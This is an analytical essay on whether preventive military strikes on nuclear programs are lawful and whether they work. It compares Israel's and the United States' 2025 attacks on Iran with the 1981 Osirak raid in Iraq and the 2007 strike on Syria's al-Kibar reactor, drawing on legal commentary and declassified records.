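*Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025) forwarded to the Council a letter from Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, four days after Israel began bombing. Sa'ar described an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear weapon and missile programs. He wrote that intelligence had confirmed that Iran was speeding up secret work on a bomb, cited the Board's noncompliance finding, and said that Iran planned to produce 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. He called the operation a last resort and "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". He also cited Iran's missile attacks on Israel in April and October 2024, accused Iran of being "substantially involved" in attacks by Hezbollah, the Houthis and Hamas, and referred to "this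 ongoing armed conflict".

The letter draws on several legal theories without choosing among them, and it does not use the term "self-defense" or mention Article 51. The only attacks Sa'ar specified as imminent were further missile and proxy attacks. He also claimed that the threat from the nuclear program was imminent and that time to stop it was running out, but he did not claim that Iran had a nuclear weapon or was about to use one.

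The next day, Israel's deputy attorney general wrote more clearly that Israel had launched the offensive as part of an armed conflict that had gone on for years, so others should assess it "in light of the law of armed conflict". Law professor Adil Haque quotes him in *Indefensible*, published in the online law journal Just Security. The law of armed conflict governs how a war is fought once it has started, whatever the reasons for starting it. Israel later told the UN again that it had acted "in the context of an ongoing armed conflict".

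The United States made a more conventional claim in its UN mission's *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025). Dorothy Shea, who signed it, invoked Article 51 and reported that US forces had exercised "the inherent right of collective self-defence" by bombing three nuclear sites on 22 June. She described Israel's campaign as part of "the latest stage of this international armed conflict" and wrote that the US had acted "because peaceful measures were exhausted". Shea recounted almost 47 years of Iranian hostility but never used the word "imminent".

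Collective self-defense means helping another state exercise its right to defend itself. Schmitt notes that the US could help Israel fend off missiles aimed at its cities even if Israel had started the fighting unlawfully. But bombing enrichment plants does not stop missiles in flight, so the US strikes of 22 June were lawful as collective self-defense only if Israel's own attack on the nuclear program was lawful.

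| Claim | Who made it | Does it need an imminent Iranian attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran and its allies were about to launch more missile and proxy attacks | Israel | Yes |
| June 2025 was the last chance to stop an Iranian bomb | Israel | Not one due within days, but on Schmitt's test Iran must have committed itself to attacking |
| A war was already under way | Israel and the United States | No, but force must still be necessary and proportionate, on most lawyers' view |
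| The United States was defending Israel | United States | Only if Israel's own claim needs one |

### Whether June 2025 was a last chance

Within hours of Israel's attack, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic published the first prominent verdict on its legality. Middle East Eye quotes him as writing that on the known facts it was "almost certainly illegal", and reports his view that most international lawyers consider preventive self-defense untenable. Schmitt agrees that the operation was not lawful self-defense if "imminent" means about to happen, but his own test is the one Israel has the best chance of meeting.

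Schmitt cites statements by Iran's leaders as evidence of intent. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then the supreme leader, had predicted or called for Israel's destruction for 25 years, most recently that May. Schmitt argues that if there was doubt about whether Khamenei meant it, the side making the threats should bear the risk of a misunderstanding, and that a state whose existence is at stake deserves more leeway. Haque thinks it unreasonable to infer from such speeches that Iran would launch a nuclear attack. Israel has dozens of nuclear weapons and Iran had none, so an attack would have meant the end of Iran and its government, whose overriding aim was to survive. Haque adds that hateful words are not enough to justify a war, and that nobody would have survived the Cold War if they were.

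Capability is harder for Israel to establish. Nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon, and in March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that the intelligence agencies still believed Iran was not building one. She also reported that its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. Schmitt addresses this problem by extending "capability" to include a weapon that a state is likely to acquire soon, especially if the state could then hide it underground.

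As for whether this was Israel's last opportunity to act, American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet for a sixth round of talks on 15 June, two days after the attack. Schmitt allows that Israel may have been right to think the talks useless, and that Iran supported this view when it responded to the Board's finding by promising to build another enrichment plant in a secure location. But he also says the finding should have led to a referral to the Council and more diplomacy. The timing also had military causes, since Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defenses the previous October, and its defense minister said that Iran was "more exposed than ever" to strikes on its nuclear facilities. That was a reason to think June offered a good chance to strike, but not that it offered the last one.

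Schmitt concludes that lawyers can make a colorable argument either way, and that the argument for Israel needs "a somewhat liberal interpretation" of each condition. On that reading, if threatening speeches are enough to show intent, a growing uranium stock to show capability, and a plan to dig deeper to show that time is short, almost any hostile state with a large enrichment program would meet the test. The United States rejected a similar argument after Osirak, saying that another state's military capacity "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". Brian Finucane, a former US government lawyer, recalls that statement in Just Security's *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran*.

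Gill asks for persuasive evidence that Iran could launch an attack in the foreseeable future and had taken concrete steps toward one, though he does not insist on a specific date either. He found no public evidence of such steps. Israel may have had better evidence that it did not disclose. Federica D'Alessandra, an international lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, notes that Israel's case relies heavily on undisclosed intelligence, and that a state using force bears the burden of showing imminence. On the public evidence, Israel did not meet that burden.

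### Whether a war was already under way

In Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, Israeli legal scholars Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany accept that preventive self-defense is unlawful, even against a nuclear program, but argue that Israel did not need to rely on it. In their view, Iran and Israel had been at war since about October 2023. Groups that Iran armed and influenced had been attacking Israel for 20 months, the two states had hit each other directly in April and October 2024, and Iranian commanders kept promising more attacks. They therefore see Israel's June campaign as an escalation within that war, and argue that a state already fighting in self-defense may act against a growing danger earlier than a state at peace could.

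This theory removes the need for an imminent attack, but it leaves open how much the state of war permits. The late Yoram Dinstein, a leading Israeli authority on the law of war, held that a state fighting in self-defense may continue until it has crushed the enemy. According to a reply from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the legal scholars Corn and Kittrie likewise argue that by June 2025 only the rules on how to fight applied. Cohen and Shany reject this extreme position and think each major step in a war must be necessary and proportionate to the aims of self-defense. They admit that the scale of Israel's operation raises hard questions, since it came at a time when fewer of Iran's allies were still fighting.

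Haque objects that treating an existing conflict as permission to strike confuses an armed conflict with an armed attack. The capture of one soldier may be enough to start an armed conflict, because lawyers define the term broadly so that the Geneva Conventions protect as many people as possible. Only an armed attack gives a state the right to use force, and lawyers define that term narrowly so that self-defense does not undo the general ban on force. Haque adds that the theory would have left Iran equally free to bomb Israel before 12 June.

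Schmitt reaches a similar result by different reasoning. He has no doubt that the two countries had long been at war, but he argues that when fighting has lulled and then changes in kind, as it did when Israel turned to Iran's nuclear sites, the attacker has to justify the new operation afresh. That again raises the question of whether this was Israel's last chance to act. Proportionality is a further obstacle. Milanovic, in comments quoted by Cohen and Shany, could not see how occasional missiles from Hezbollah or the Houthis made it necessary to bomb nuclear facilities and kill Iran's military leadership. Finucane makes a similar point about the United States, which cited Iran's 2024 missile attacks in its letter to justify strikes aimed "solely" at the nuclear program.

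The war of 2026 made the theory of an ongoing armed conflict more important. In a March letter, the United States (2026) told the Council that its new campaign was "the latest stage" of the armed conflict it had reported the previous June. A State Department statement that April, which appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, made the same connection, although an eight-month ceasefire had separated the two campaigns. Finucane found the March letter unconvincing in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*. A reply to the April statement, also in Just Security, called the ongoing conflict "a true red herring" because the US had not shown that Iran had committed an armed attack on either ally.

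The sequence supports Haque's worry about lulls. If each round of fighting helps justify the next, a state that first strikes on weak legal grounds has stronger grounds for its second strike, and a ceasefire does little to restore the ban on force.

### Whether a deadlocked Council revives self-help

Some blame the Security Council for unilateral strikes, arguing that states gave up the right to use force in return for the Council's protection and may take that right back when the Council fails. Cohen and Shany suggest, more mildly, that a state already at war has more reason to act early if the Council is unlikely to step in. Neither the Israeli nor the American letter of June 2025 blamed the Council.

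The main authority against the theory is *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. In October 1946, mines exploded under British warships in a strait off Albania. Britain announced that it would sweep the strait for mines, and Albania refused to consent to any sweep in its own waters. The Royal Navy swept those waters anyway in November, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by. Britain argued that it had to secure the mines as evidence before someone removed them, and later called the operation self-help.

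The court rejected both defenses. It held that a right of intervention could have no place in international law, "whatever be the present defects in international organization", and would in practice belong to the most powerful states. The judges treated Albania's evasions as "extenuating circumstances" but still declared that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. They were more tolerant of a British voyage through the strait in October, with crews at action stations, because Britain was using a right of passage that Albania had unlawfully denied.

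In the Corfu Channel case, Britain had a stronger claim to self-help than a state that fears a future bomb, because the explosions had already happened. But Britain was seeking evidence, not trying to survive, so a government facing a nuclear threat could argue that the court never considered a situation like its own. The text of the UN Charter is harder to dispute. Under Article 51, the right of self-defense lasts until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures, so a right created by an armed attack continues if the Council does nothing. Nothing in the article suggests that inaction can create the right. And if a veto released states from the ban on force, any permanent member could free its allies to attack by voting no.

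The 2004 panel had a more practical reply. If the Council refuses to authorize preventive force, the panel wrote in a passage that iranians.global reprints, there will be "by definition, time to pursue other strategies", such as negotiation, deterrence and containment. There is time because the attack is not imminent, but that offers little comfort to a government that expects to lose its military option in the meantime and doubts that deterrence will work. The panel is asking that government to live with a nuclear-armed enemy, as many states already do.

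### Whether silence changed the law

Customary law forms from what states do and their belief that the law permits or requires it, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. States can also change the accepted meaning of a treaty by how they apply it. The Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid in 1981, few governments protested the strike on the Syrian reactor in 2007, and in June 2025 the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. An argument that the law now allows strikes on nuclear programs would start from that trend.

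Gill gives several reasons to resist the conclusion. Silence and expressions of "understanding" are not evidence that a government thinks an act lawful. In 2007 governments had little to respond to, because Israel kept the attack secret and offered no legal justification, and Syria had its own reasons to hide what Israel had destroyed. Most states also regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm, a rule of the highest rank, and a new exception would need the support of nearly all states.

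The reactions of 2025 fall far short of that. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned Israel's attack. At the Security Council meeting on 22 June, Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that the American strikes were legal, and only Israel clearly supported them. A petition by international law scholars on the blog Völkerrechtsblog called Israel's campaign aggression. Some statements were friendlier, but a government can affirm Israel's right of self-defense, which no one disputes, without accepting that it covered this attack.

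The attackers' own letters are also evidence against a change in the law. Neither government claimed a right to destroy nuclear programs as such. Both appealed to imminent threats, last resorts, collective defense and an existing war, all ideas that the old rule already contains or that lawyers have tried to fit into it.

Muted reactions may still reduce the consequences of breaking the rule. Gill considers whether states might treat some strikes as excusable though unlawful. His possible examples are the US naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999 and perhaps the 2007 attack on Syria. In each case, he argues, a negotiated settlement was almost impossible and the force was proportionate to the emergency. He doubts that the 2025 campaign qualifies, because talks were continuing when it began and the attackers went well beyond the nuclear program, killing military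 leaders and demanding "unconditional surrender".

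## Iraq, 1981: whether bombing Osirak delayed or hastened a bomb

Supporters of preventive strikes usually cite Iraq as proof that they can work. On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed the Osirak reactor in less than two minutes and all returned safely. Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when the United States and its allies defeated it ten years later. Whether the bombing explains that outcome depends on how much the reactor could have helped Iraq build a bomb and on what Iraq did after losing it.

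### A French reactor under inspection

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since the treaty took effect in 1970. According to the political scientist Dan Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), it began to consider nuclear weapons as early as 1971 because it feared an Israeli arsenal. Around the end of 1974, it asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that makes plutonium efficiently and could have produced enough for five to eight warheads a year. France declined, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor of its Osiris design and a much smaller one. The larger reactor, which Iraq called Tamuz-1 and most others call Osirak, sat in a pool of ordinary water and was a far less efficient source of plutonium than the gas-graphite type.

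There were good reasons to suspect Iraq's intentions. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", whatever its declared purpose. Iraq also insisted on weapon-grade fuel, enriched to 93 percent. France tried to change the contract to supply Caramel, a substitute it had developed that was enriched to only 7 percent, but Iraq refused and received about 12 kilograms of the original fuel in June 1980. At the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, read out a press report in which someone at the IAEA said that if asked whether Iraq had nuclear weapons in mind, "a lot of people at the agency thought it probably did".

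Israel raised its concerns with France in 1977. Reiter writes that Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulouse in April 1979, damaging both reactor cores before they could be shipped.

IAEA inspectors were present when the first fuel reached Iraq. They counted and identified the fuel elements and measured their enrichment, according to *Safeguards and Tamuz*, an article that Hans Gruemm, the Agency's head of safeguards, published six months after the raid. The shipment contained 12 kilograms, less than half the Agency's "significant quantity" of 25, so Gruemm planned only two or three inspections a year until more fuel arrived. French technicians worked at the reactor all the time and filed daily reports.

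Iranian jets bombed Osirak before Israel did, in September 1980, during the opening days of the Iran-Iraq War. They hit "only secondary buildings", according to the CIA. The raid disrupted inspections more than it damaged the reactor. Iraq restricted access, blacked out the site and told the IAEA in November that its inspectors could not come for the time being. The State Department had cabled Paris on 11 October to ask whether French officials could still get to the fuel, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). Some French technicians stayed and kept their access. IAEA inspectors returned in January 1981, working at night and in some rooms by flashlight, and accounted for all of the fuel. They planned to come back in early June but postponed the visit to the end of the month because the IAEA Board was meeting in Vienna.

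### The raid and the response

Eight American-made F-16s flew through Jordanian and Saudi airspace to reach Baghdad. Their bombs wrecked the larger reactor, which had never run, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Jeffrey Fields in an article for the University of Southern California's Dornsife college. They missed the small reactor next door. When inspectors entered the building that November, they found that Iraq still had the weapon-grade uranium in its 39 French fuel assemblies, 38 of which were in the small reactor's pool and one in a rack.

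When Israel attacked, the IAEA Board had not found Iraq in noncompliance, and nobody had asked the Security Council to act. The Board's resolution of 12 June, which the IAEA sent to New York in its *Telegram dated 12 June 1981 from the Director-General* (1981), noted the Director General's statement that Iraq had met its safeguards obligations "to the satisfaction of the Agency". The Board condemned the attack, reaffirmed its confidence in safeguards and recommended that the General Conference cut off technical assistance to Israel and consider suspending its membership rights. The resolution passed by 29 votes to 2, with three abstentions. The United States voted against it.

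A week later, on 19 June, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487. Besides telling Israel to refrain from further attacks and threats, and calling the raid a serious threat to safeguards, the Council:

- condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter;
- recognized the right of Iraq and all other states to develop peaceful nuclear programs;
- called on Israel "urgently to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards";
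- declared that Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress".

The resolution imposed no sanctions and did not invoke Chapter VII, so Israel faced no penalty for ignoring it. Blum said Israel would treat the resolution "with the respect it deserves". Uganda and the Soviet Union had wanted the Council to use its Chapter VII powers. Iraq's foreign minister blamed the threat of an American veto for the omission, and said it would encourage Israel to strike again.

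Declassified papers support Iraq's account of the American position. Two days after the raid, Raymond Tanter, a National Security Council aide, recommended a "middle course" that would distance Washington from the strike without punishing Israel severely (*Memorandum for Richard V. Allen from Raymond Tanter*, 1981). The Pentagon wanted a harsher response, and an Israeli report of 10 June describes a Pentagon paper whose options included cutting economic aid, halting arms sales and demanding international oversight of Dimona, Israel's own reactor (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1981). On 12 June President Ronald Reagan approved Secretary of State Alexander Haig's strategy to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment".

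The United States suspended further deliveries of F-16s to Israel while it reviewed the raid. Israel had bought the aircraft on condition that it use them only in legitimate self-defense. But within about a week, the national security adviser told Reagan that he did not have to decide whether Israel had broken US law. Giordana Pulcini and Or Rabinowitz describe the episode in the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, and add that officials were discovering that the previous administration had received clear indications that Israel meant to strike.

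The US ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, voted for Resolution 487 but narrowed its meaning. She told the Council that her government would accept nothing "unfairly punitive" and considered the raid a violation of the Charter "solely" because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. On that reasoning, the same attack might have been lawful if Israel had first appealed to the Council without success.

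The IAEA went further than the Council. In September 1981 its General Conference declared the raid an attack on the Agency itself and suspended technical assistance to Israel. Only weeks of Western lobbying kept it from also suspending Israel's membership rights, according to *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981), by the US State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. The Conference agreed to reconsider suspension in 1982 if Israel had not complied with Resolution 487. When it met that September, it rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and Washington stopped paying its contributions. The United States returned in February 1983, once Israel's status was settled. The dispute arguably hurt the Agency more than the loss of technical assistance hurt Israel. Israel never complied with the Council's demand that it accept safeguards,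 which the General Conference was still recalling in 1987 in a resolution passed by 48 votes to 29 with 12 abstentions (IAEA 1987).

### Whether Iraq could have made a bomb at Osirak

Gruemm described two ways to get bomb material from the reactor. The simpler was to take the uranium out of the fuel. Three French scientists, whose memorandum Blum quoted to the Council, thought Iraq already had enough for two bombs. Iraq's planners seem to have disagreed, since in 1990 they intended to combine the French fuel with another 14 kilograms of enriched uranium to make a device. Later deliveries might have brought the stock above the Agency's threshold, after which Gruemm planned to send inspectors every two weeks. Removing enough fuel for a bomb would also have shut the reactor down.

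The second way was to make plutonium, which would have required Iraq to:

1. Replace parts of the core with 15 to 20 elements of natural or depleted uranium and surround the core with a blanket of the same material.
2. Run the reactor hard enough to use up several loads of French fuel a year.
3. Move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool, about 1,200 times for a single weapon.
4. Separate the plutonium in "hot cells", shielded laboratories that Italy had supplied.

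Iraq had natural uranium and hot cells. Israel claimed that its bombs had destroyed a secret laboratory 40 meters below the reactor, but later corrected the depth to four meters. Gruemm replied that this was the vault for the control-rod machinery, that inspectors knew about it, and that its concrete and steel ceiling made it useless for producing plutonium.

Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made varied enormously. Reiter collected most of the estimates below, including one from Jeremy Tamsett, whose 2004 article Reiter considers the best defense of the strike. The last column gives the time needed to produce eight kilograms, the Agency's significant quantity, not counting the time to separate the plutonium and build a weapon.

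| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to reach 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, no blanket around the core | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, with a blanket | 10 kg | About 10 months |
| Gruemm, best possible arrangement | 8 to 16 kg | 6 to 12 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | About 4 months |

Gruemm and the CIA expected anyone who inspected the reactor to notice the changes needed to reach the higher figures. An inspector could see a uranium blanket by looking into the pool. France would also have noticed that Iraq was using far more fuel than its research required.

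Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, disputed this. He told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that there were no arrangements for cameras in the reactor. He and other critics also argued that:

- Iraq could invent reasons to keep inspectors out, as it had in 1980;
- the Agency could not inspect the hot cells freely;
- Iraq could make plutonium between visits, and a wartime blackout would blind any cameras.

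Gruemm, who did not name Richter, dismissed the claims of "a former inspector who actually was never in Iraq". This weakens Richter's authority but does not answer his argument, because anyone who knew the inspection rules could find gaps in them. There are better answers on the substance. The Agency had not yet written the detailed inspection plan because the reactor had not started, and its standard approach for such reactors included tamper-proof cameras. Iraq had said it would accept any arrangement that did not single it out. The hot cells were useless without irradiated uranium from the reactor, and foreign technicians worked nearby. Iraq did shut inspectors out in 1980, but all the fuel was still there when they returned.

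Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear physicist who later defected, gave conflicting accounts of whether Iraq could have evaded inspections at Osirak. In 1998 he co-wrote an article reporting that Iraqis had believed they could outwit the inspectors. In 2003 he conceded that "it was difficult to cheat using that reactor". Imad Khadduri, another scientist in the program, called the idea of secretly making plutonium there "delusional".

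Most of these answers rely on France more than on the IAEA. French technicians would have watched the site between inspections, and France could have ended the project by withholding fuel. After the raid, France decided to supply a rebuilt reactor only with Caramel fuel, and Reiter thinks it might well have done the same if Israel had never attacked. But the agreement guaranteed French technicians access to the site only until 1989. Iraq could have waited, learned to run the reactor, and then expelled everyone.

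The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman called the safeguards mechanism "good and reasonable as long as it is respected", but objected that a state could simply leave the NPT. Gruemm quoted him with some sympathy. He admitted that detection deters only if punishment follows, and asked whether the Security Council's procedure for punishing violators was as effective as the Agency's for catching them. Khadduri answered that even if Iraq had expelled the French, it would have had too little fuel to make plutonium for long.

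### What Iraq did after losing the reactor

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979. He eventually put Jafar in charge of the nuclear program. According to the scientists' memoirs, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq could not keep Israel at bay "without something to deter them with", and that the goal from then on was to build a weapon in secret.

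Reiter, citing Jafar and Hamza, reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Hamza's reliability is disputed. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, called him a "professional liar", and Hamza's co-author came to think that he exaggerated. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* cites the journalist Bob Woodward's lower figure of 5,000 people. All these figures indicate rapid growth, but they don't show how much of it the raid caused, or that Iraq was getting closer to a bomb at the same rate. A country that can no longer buy a reactor has to build its own industry, which takes far more people and money, so a defender of the strike could cite the same figures as evidence that it forced Iraq to use more of both.

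The new program relied mainly on enriching uranium. The CIA-sponsored Duelfer Report, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), concluded that losing the reactor and failing to replace it "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" by the mid-1980s. Iraq also planned a secret plutonium reactor in 1985, but the project never got beyond theoretical studies.

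Iraq hid the work well. Soviet intelligence officers taught it to disguise and disperse its factories. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, arguing, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real program went on elsewhere. The raid made the deception easier because it gave other governments reason to think the danger was over.

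Progress was slow. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected them to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would also have had enough material for one bomb. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated two bombs by 1995 and enough uranium for three a year by 1997. After invading Kuwait, Saddam ordered a crash program that would have used the French fuel that the Israeli strike had not destroyed. Some UN inspectors thought this could have produced a device by mid-1991, but Reiter doubts it, since Iraq had not yet built the necessary centrifuges or solved several bomb design problems.

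Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists, and found that the attack had "mixed effects". It set off a covert weapons program "that did not previously exist", but forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical path. The program was grossly inefficient, yet by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. She argued in an International Security policy brief that year, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how to run a better reactor later, out of the inspectors' sight, and had never meant to make plutonium for a bomb there.

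Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter disagree about how committed Iraq was to building a bomb before the raid. Reiter believes that Iraq already meant to make one with plutonium from Osirak, and he repeats Hamza's account that Saddam ordered scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. Braut-Hegghammer calls Iraq's efforts before the raid "directionless and disorganized". If Reiter is right, the strike enlarged and redirected an existing project. Braut-Hegghammer's view is a stronger argument against the strike, because it implies that the bombing turned a vague ambition into a real one.

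### What Iraq would have done without the strike

Those who argue that the raid delayed a bomb point out that Iraq had none in 1991. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the job easier. Kenneth Pollack, a former National Security Council official, argued that the raid only delayed Iraq, but long enough to keep it from having a bomb during the war, after which sanctions and inspections ended its chances. Israel's former prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years. Tamsett argued that destroying the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which turned out to be too hard.

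The mechanism is plausible, and Braut-Hegghammer's finding that enrichment was a slower route supports part of it. But the strike prevented a bomb in that decade only if the plutonium route would have produced one by 1991. Iraq would have had to deceive or expel the French, keep enough fuel to run the reactor, separate the plutonium and finish a weapon. Reiter points out that in 1991, after years of work by a much larger staff, Iraq still had not fully mastered the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core or the device that starts the chain reaction. Iraq would have faced these problems with either material. He concludes that Iraq would probably have had no bomb by 1991 even without the attack.

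The critics' case also depends on guesses. To blame the strike for the enrichment program, they have to assume that Iraq would otherwise have started one later, on a smaller scale, or not at all. Saddam's fear of Israel's arsenal and his rivalry with revolutionary Iran both predated the raid. If inspectors had frustrated him at Osirak, he might have started a secret program anyway. Reiter accepts this possibility but thinks the attack probably brought the secret program forward. Iraq might also have run both projects at once, using the French reactor to train people for the secret one. Critics cannot assume that the Agency would have caught the secret project, because it missed such a program in the 1980s.

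The argument that Osirak itself would have armed Iraq by 1991 is the weakest of these, because it assumes that many people would have failed to notice a great deal. How far the raid hastened a bomb is harder to judge. Saddam's release of Jafar and the turn to secrecy within months of the attack suggest that it changed his priorities, but nobody knows what he would have done in 1985 with a working reactor, a war against Iran and the same ambitions.

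The strike's good reputation also owes a lot to the Gulf War, which nobody planned in 1981. "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" Braut-Hegghammer asked in her brief. In Iraq, Saddam invaded Kuwait several years before his centrifuges were due to be ready, and UN inspectors entered the country after his defeat. The size of the program surprised them, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. If Saddam had waited until the mid-1990s to invade, the raid might now be the standard example of a failed strike.

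## Syria, 2007 to 2011: a secret strike and a referral without an answer

Iraq had declared Osirak, and inspectors had counted its fuel. Syria had agreed to full inspection as an NPT member, but it never told the IAEA about the reactor it was building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir al-Zor. The argument that states must not bomb inspected plants therefore has little force here. The Syrian case raises the question of whether governments that discover a secret reactor should tell the inspectors or destroy it themselves.

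### The choice put to President Bush

Israeli intelligence found the reactor before the inspectors did. In the spring of 2007 Meir Dagan, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, took the evidence to the White House. Brookings dates the briefing to April. In *Bombing the Syrian Reactor*, Elliott Abrams, who was then a deputy national security adviser, dates it to May and writes that American intelligence confirmed the Israeli account. North Korea had supplied the design, and the reactor was a few months from starting up.

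The CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, according to Power Line's *Bombing the Syrian reactor* (2013), a blog post based on Abrams's account. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, said he could not find the team that would turn the material into a warhead. Bush told the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that this made it hard for him to approve a strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Book excerpt*.

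Bush's advisers met on 17 June. Only Vice President Dick Cheney thought the United States should bomb the site, The Jewish Chronicle reports. Dagan had also wanted an American strike and had urged Hayden to ask Bush for stealth bombers. Hayden's analysts expected Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to answer an American attack with all-out war. Defense Secretary Robert Gates was the most opposed to bombing and wanted Bush to warn Israel that attacking the reactor would put its relationship with Washington at risk.

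Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice proposed using the collective procedure. The United States would tell the IAEA about the reactor, demand immediate inspections and a halt to construction, and go to the Security Council if Syria refused. Bush chose this plan, backed by a threat of force.

Bush telephoned Olmert on 13 July. According to the Hudson Institute, Bush said he would send Rice to Jerusalem, where she and Olmert would hold a press conference and refer al-Kibar to the IAEA and the UN. Olmert thought this would only help Assad save what he had built. In Abrams's version, Olmert replied, "If you're not going to act against the reactor, then we are." The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused* repeats that version.

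Much like Begin in 1981, Olmert worried that an attack after start-up could contaminate the river, which flows on into Iraq. A press conference would also have given up the advantage of surprise, and Syria could have stalled inspectors for the few months that remained before start-up. But Israel then waited almost eight weeks before it attacked. In that time the IAEA could at least have asked to see the building, and a refusal would have been useful evidence. Nobody told the Agency about the building. Israel rejected the diplomatic route, and the United States did not pursue it alone.

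Most accounts of these conversations come from people who took part in them and had their own advice to defend. *Revisiting Bush’s Decision on Al Kibar* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), a skeptical reading of the memoirs, found that even the account by opponents of a strike "just deepens the mystery". But the broad outline is fairly secure, since supporters and opponents of bombing agree on it.

### The strike and the cleared site

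Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. Israel did not acknowledge its role until March 2018, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor. Almost every other government kept quiet, but their silence is poor evidence that they thought the raid was lawful.

The secrecy helped avoid a war. A public boast from Israel would have pushed Assad to retaliate, and a full complaint to the Council would have drawn attention to what he had been building. Hayden later conceded in an interview with Ynet that Dagan had been right to expect restraint from Assad and his own analysts had been wrong.

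But because nobody called for an inspection, Syria had time to clear the site. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) describes satellite images from the next seven weeks, which show Syrian crews covering parts of the ruin, removing much of the surviving equipment and material, then demolishing and burying the rest. Before the attack, one pipe had carried river water to the building and another had returned it downstream, an arrangement that suits a reactor's cooling system. Afterwards, Syria removed sections of the return pipe and connected the pumps to a civilian water-treatment plant about five kilometers away, then said the pumps had always served that plant.

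On 24 April 2008, more than seven months after the strike, senior US officials released images of the reactor at a briefing in Washington. They said North Korea had helped to build it and it had been close to operating, according to a photo caption in *What the IAEA's latest findings reveal about Assad's secret nuclear program* (Malvisi, 2026). ElBaradei informed the Board on 2 June. His complaints about the withheld intelligence and the bombing became the Agency's settled position, and in its 2011 report the Agency regretted both the delay and the use of force before inspectors could establish the facts.

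### What the inspectors could still prove

Syria let inspectors visit al-Kibar once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium, along with graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the building had been a military site connected with missiles and the uranium had come from the Israeli munitions. The inspectors thought the munitions were an unlikely source because of the particles' shape and distribution. However, the graphite grains were too small to show whether the material was pure enough for a reactor, and the steel had other possible uses.

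Syria then refused a second visit and would not let inspectors see the debris or three other sites that member states had linked to the reactor. It argued that its safeguards agreement did not cover military sites. The Agency replied that the agreement has no such exemption.

The inspectors worked mainly from pictures because the building was gone. They compared the building's size and layout with those of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which produces 25 megawatts of heat. Images two governments took soon after the bombing showed the remains of a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and a pond for spent fuel. The pumps could have cooled a reactor of that size, and a missile store would not have needed them. In May 2011 the Agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, "notwithstanding the loss of substantial information".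 It could not say what the three other sites were for.

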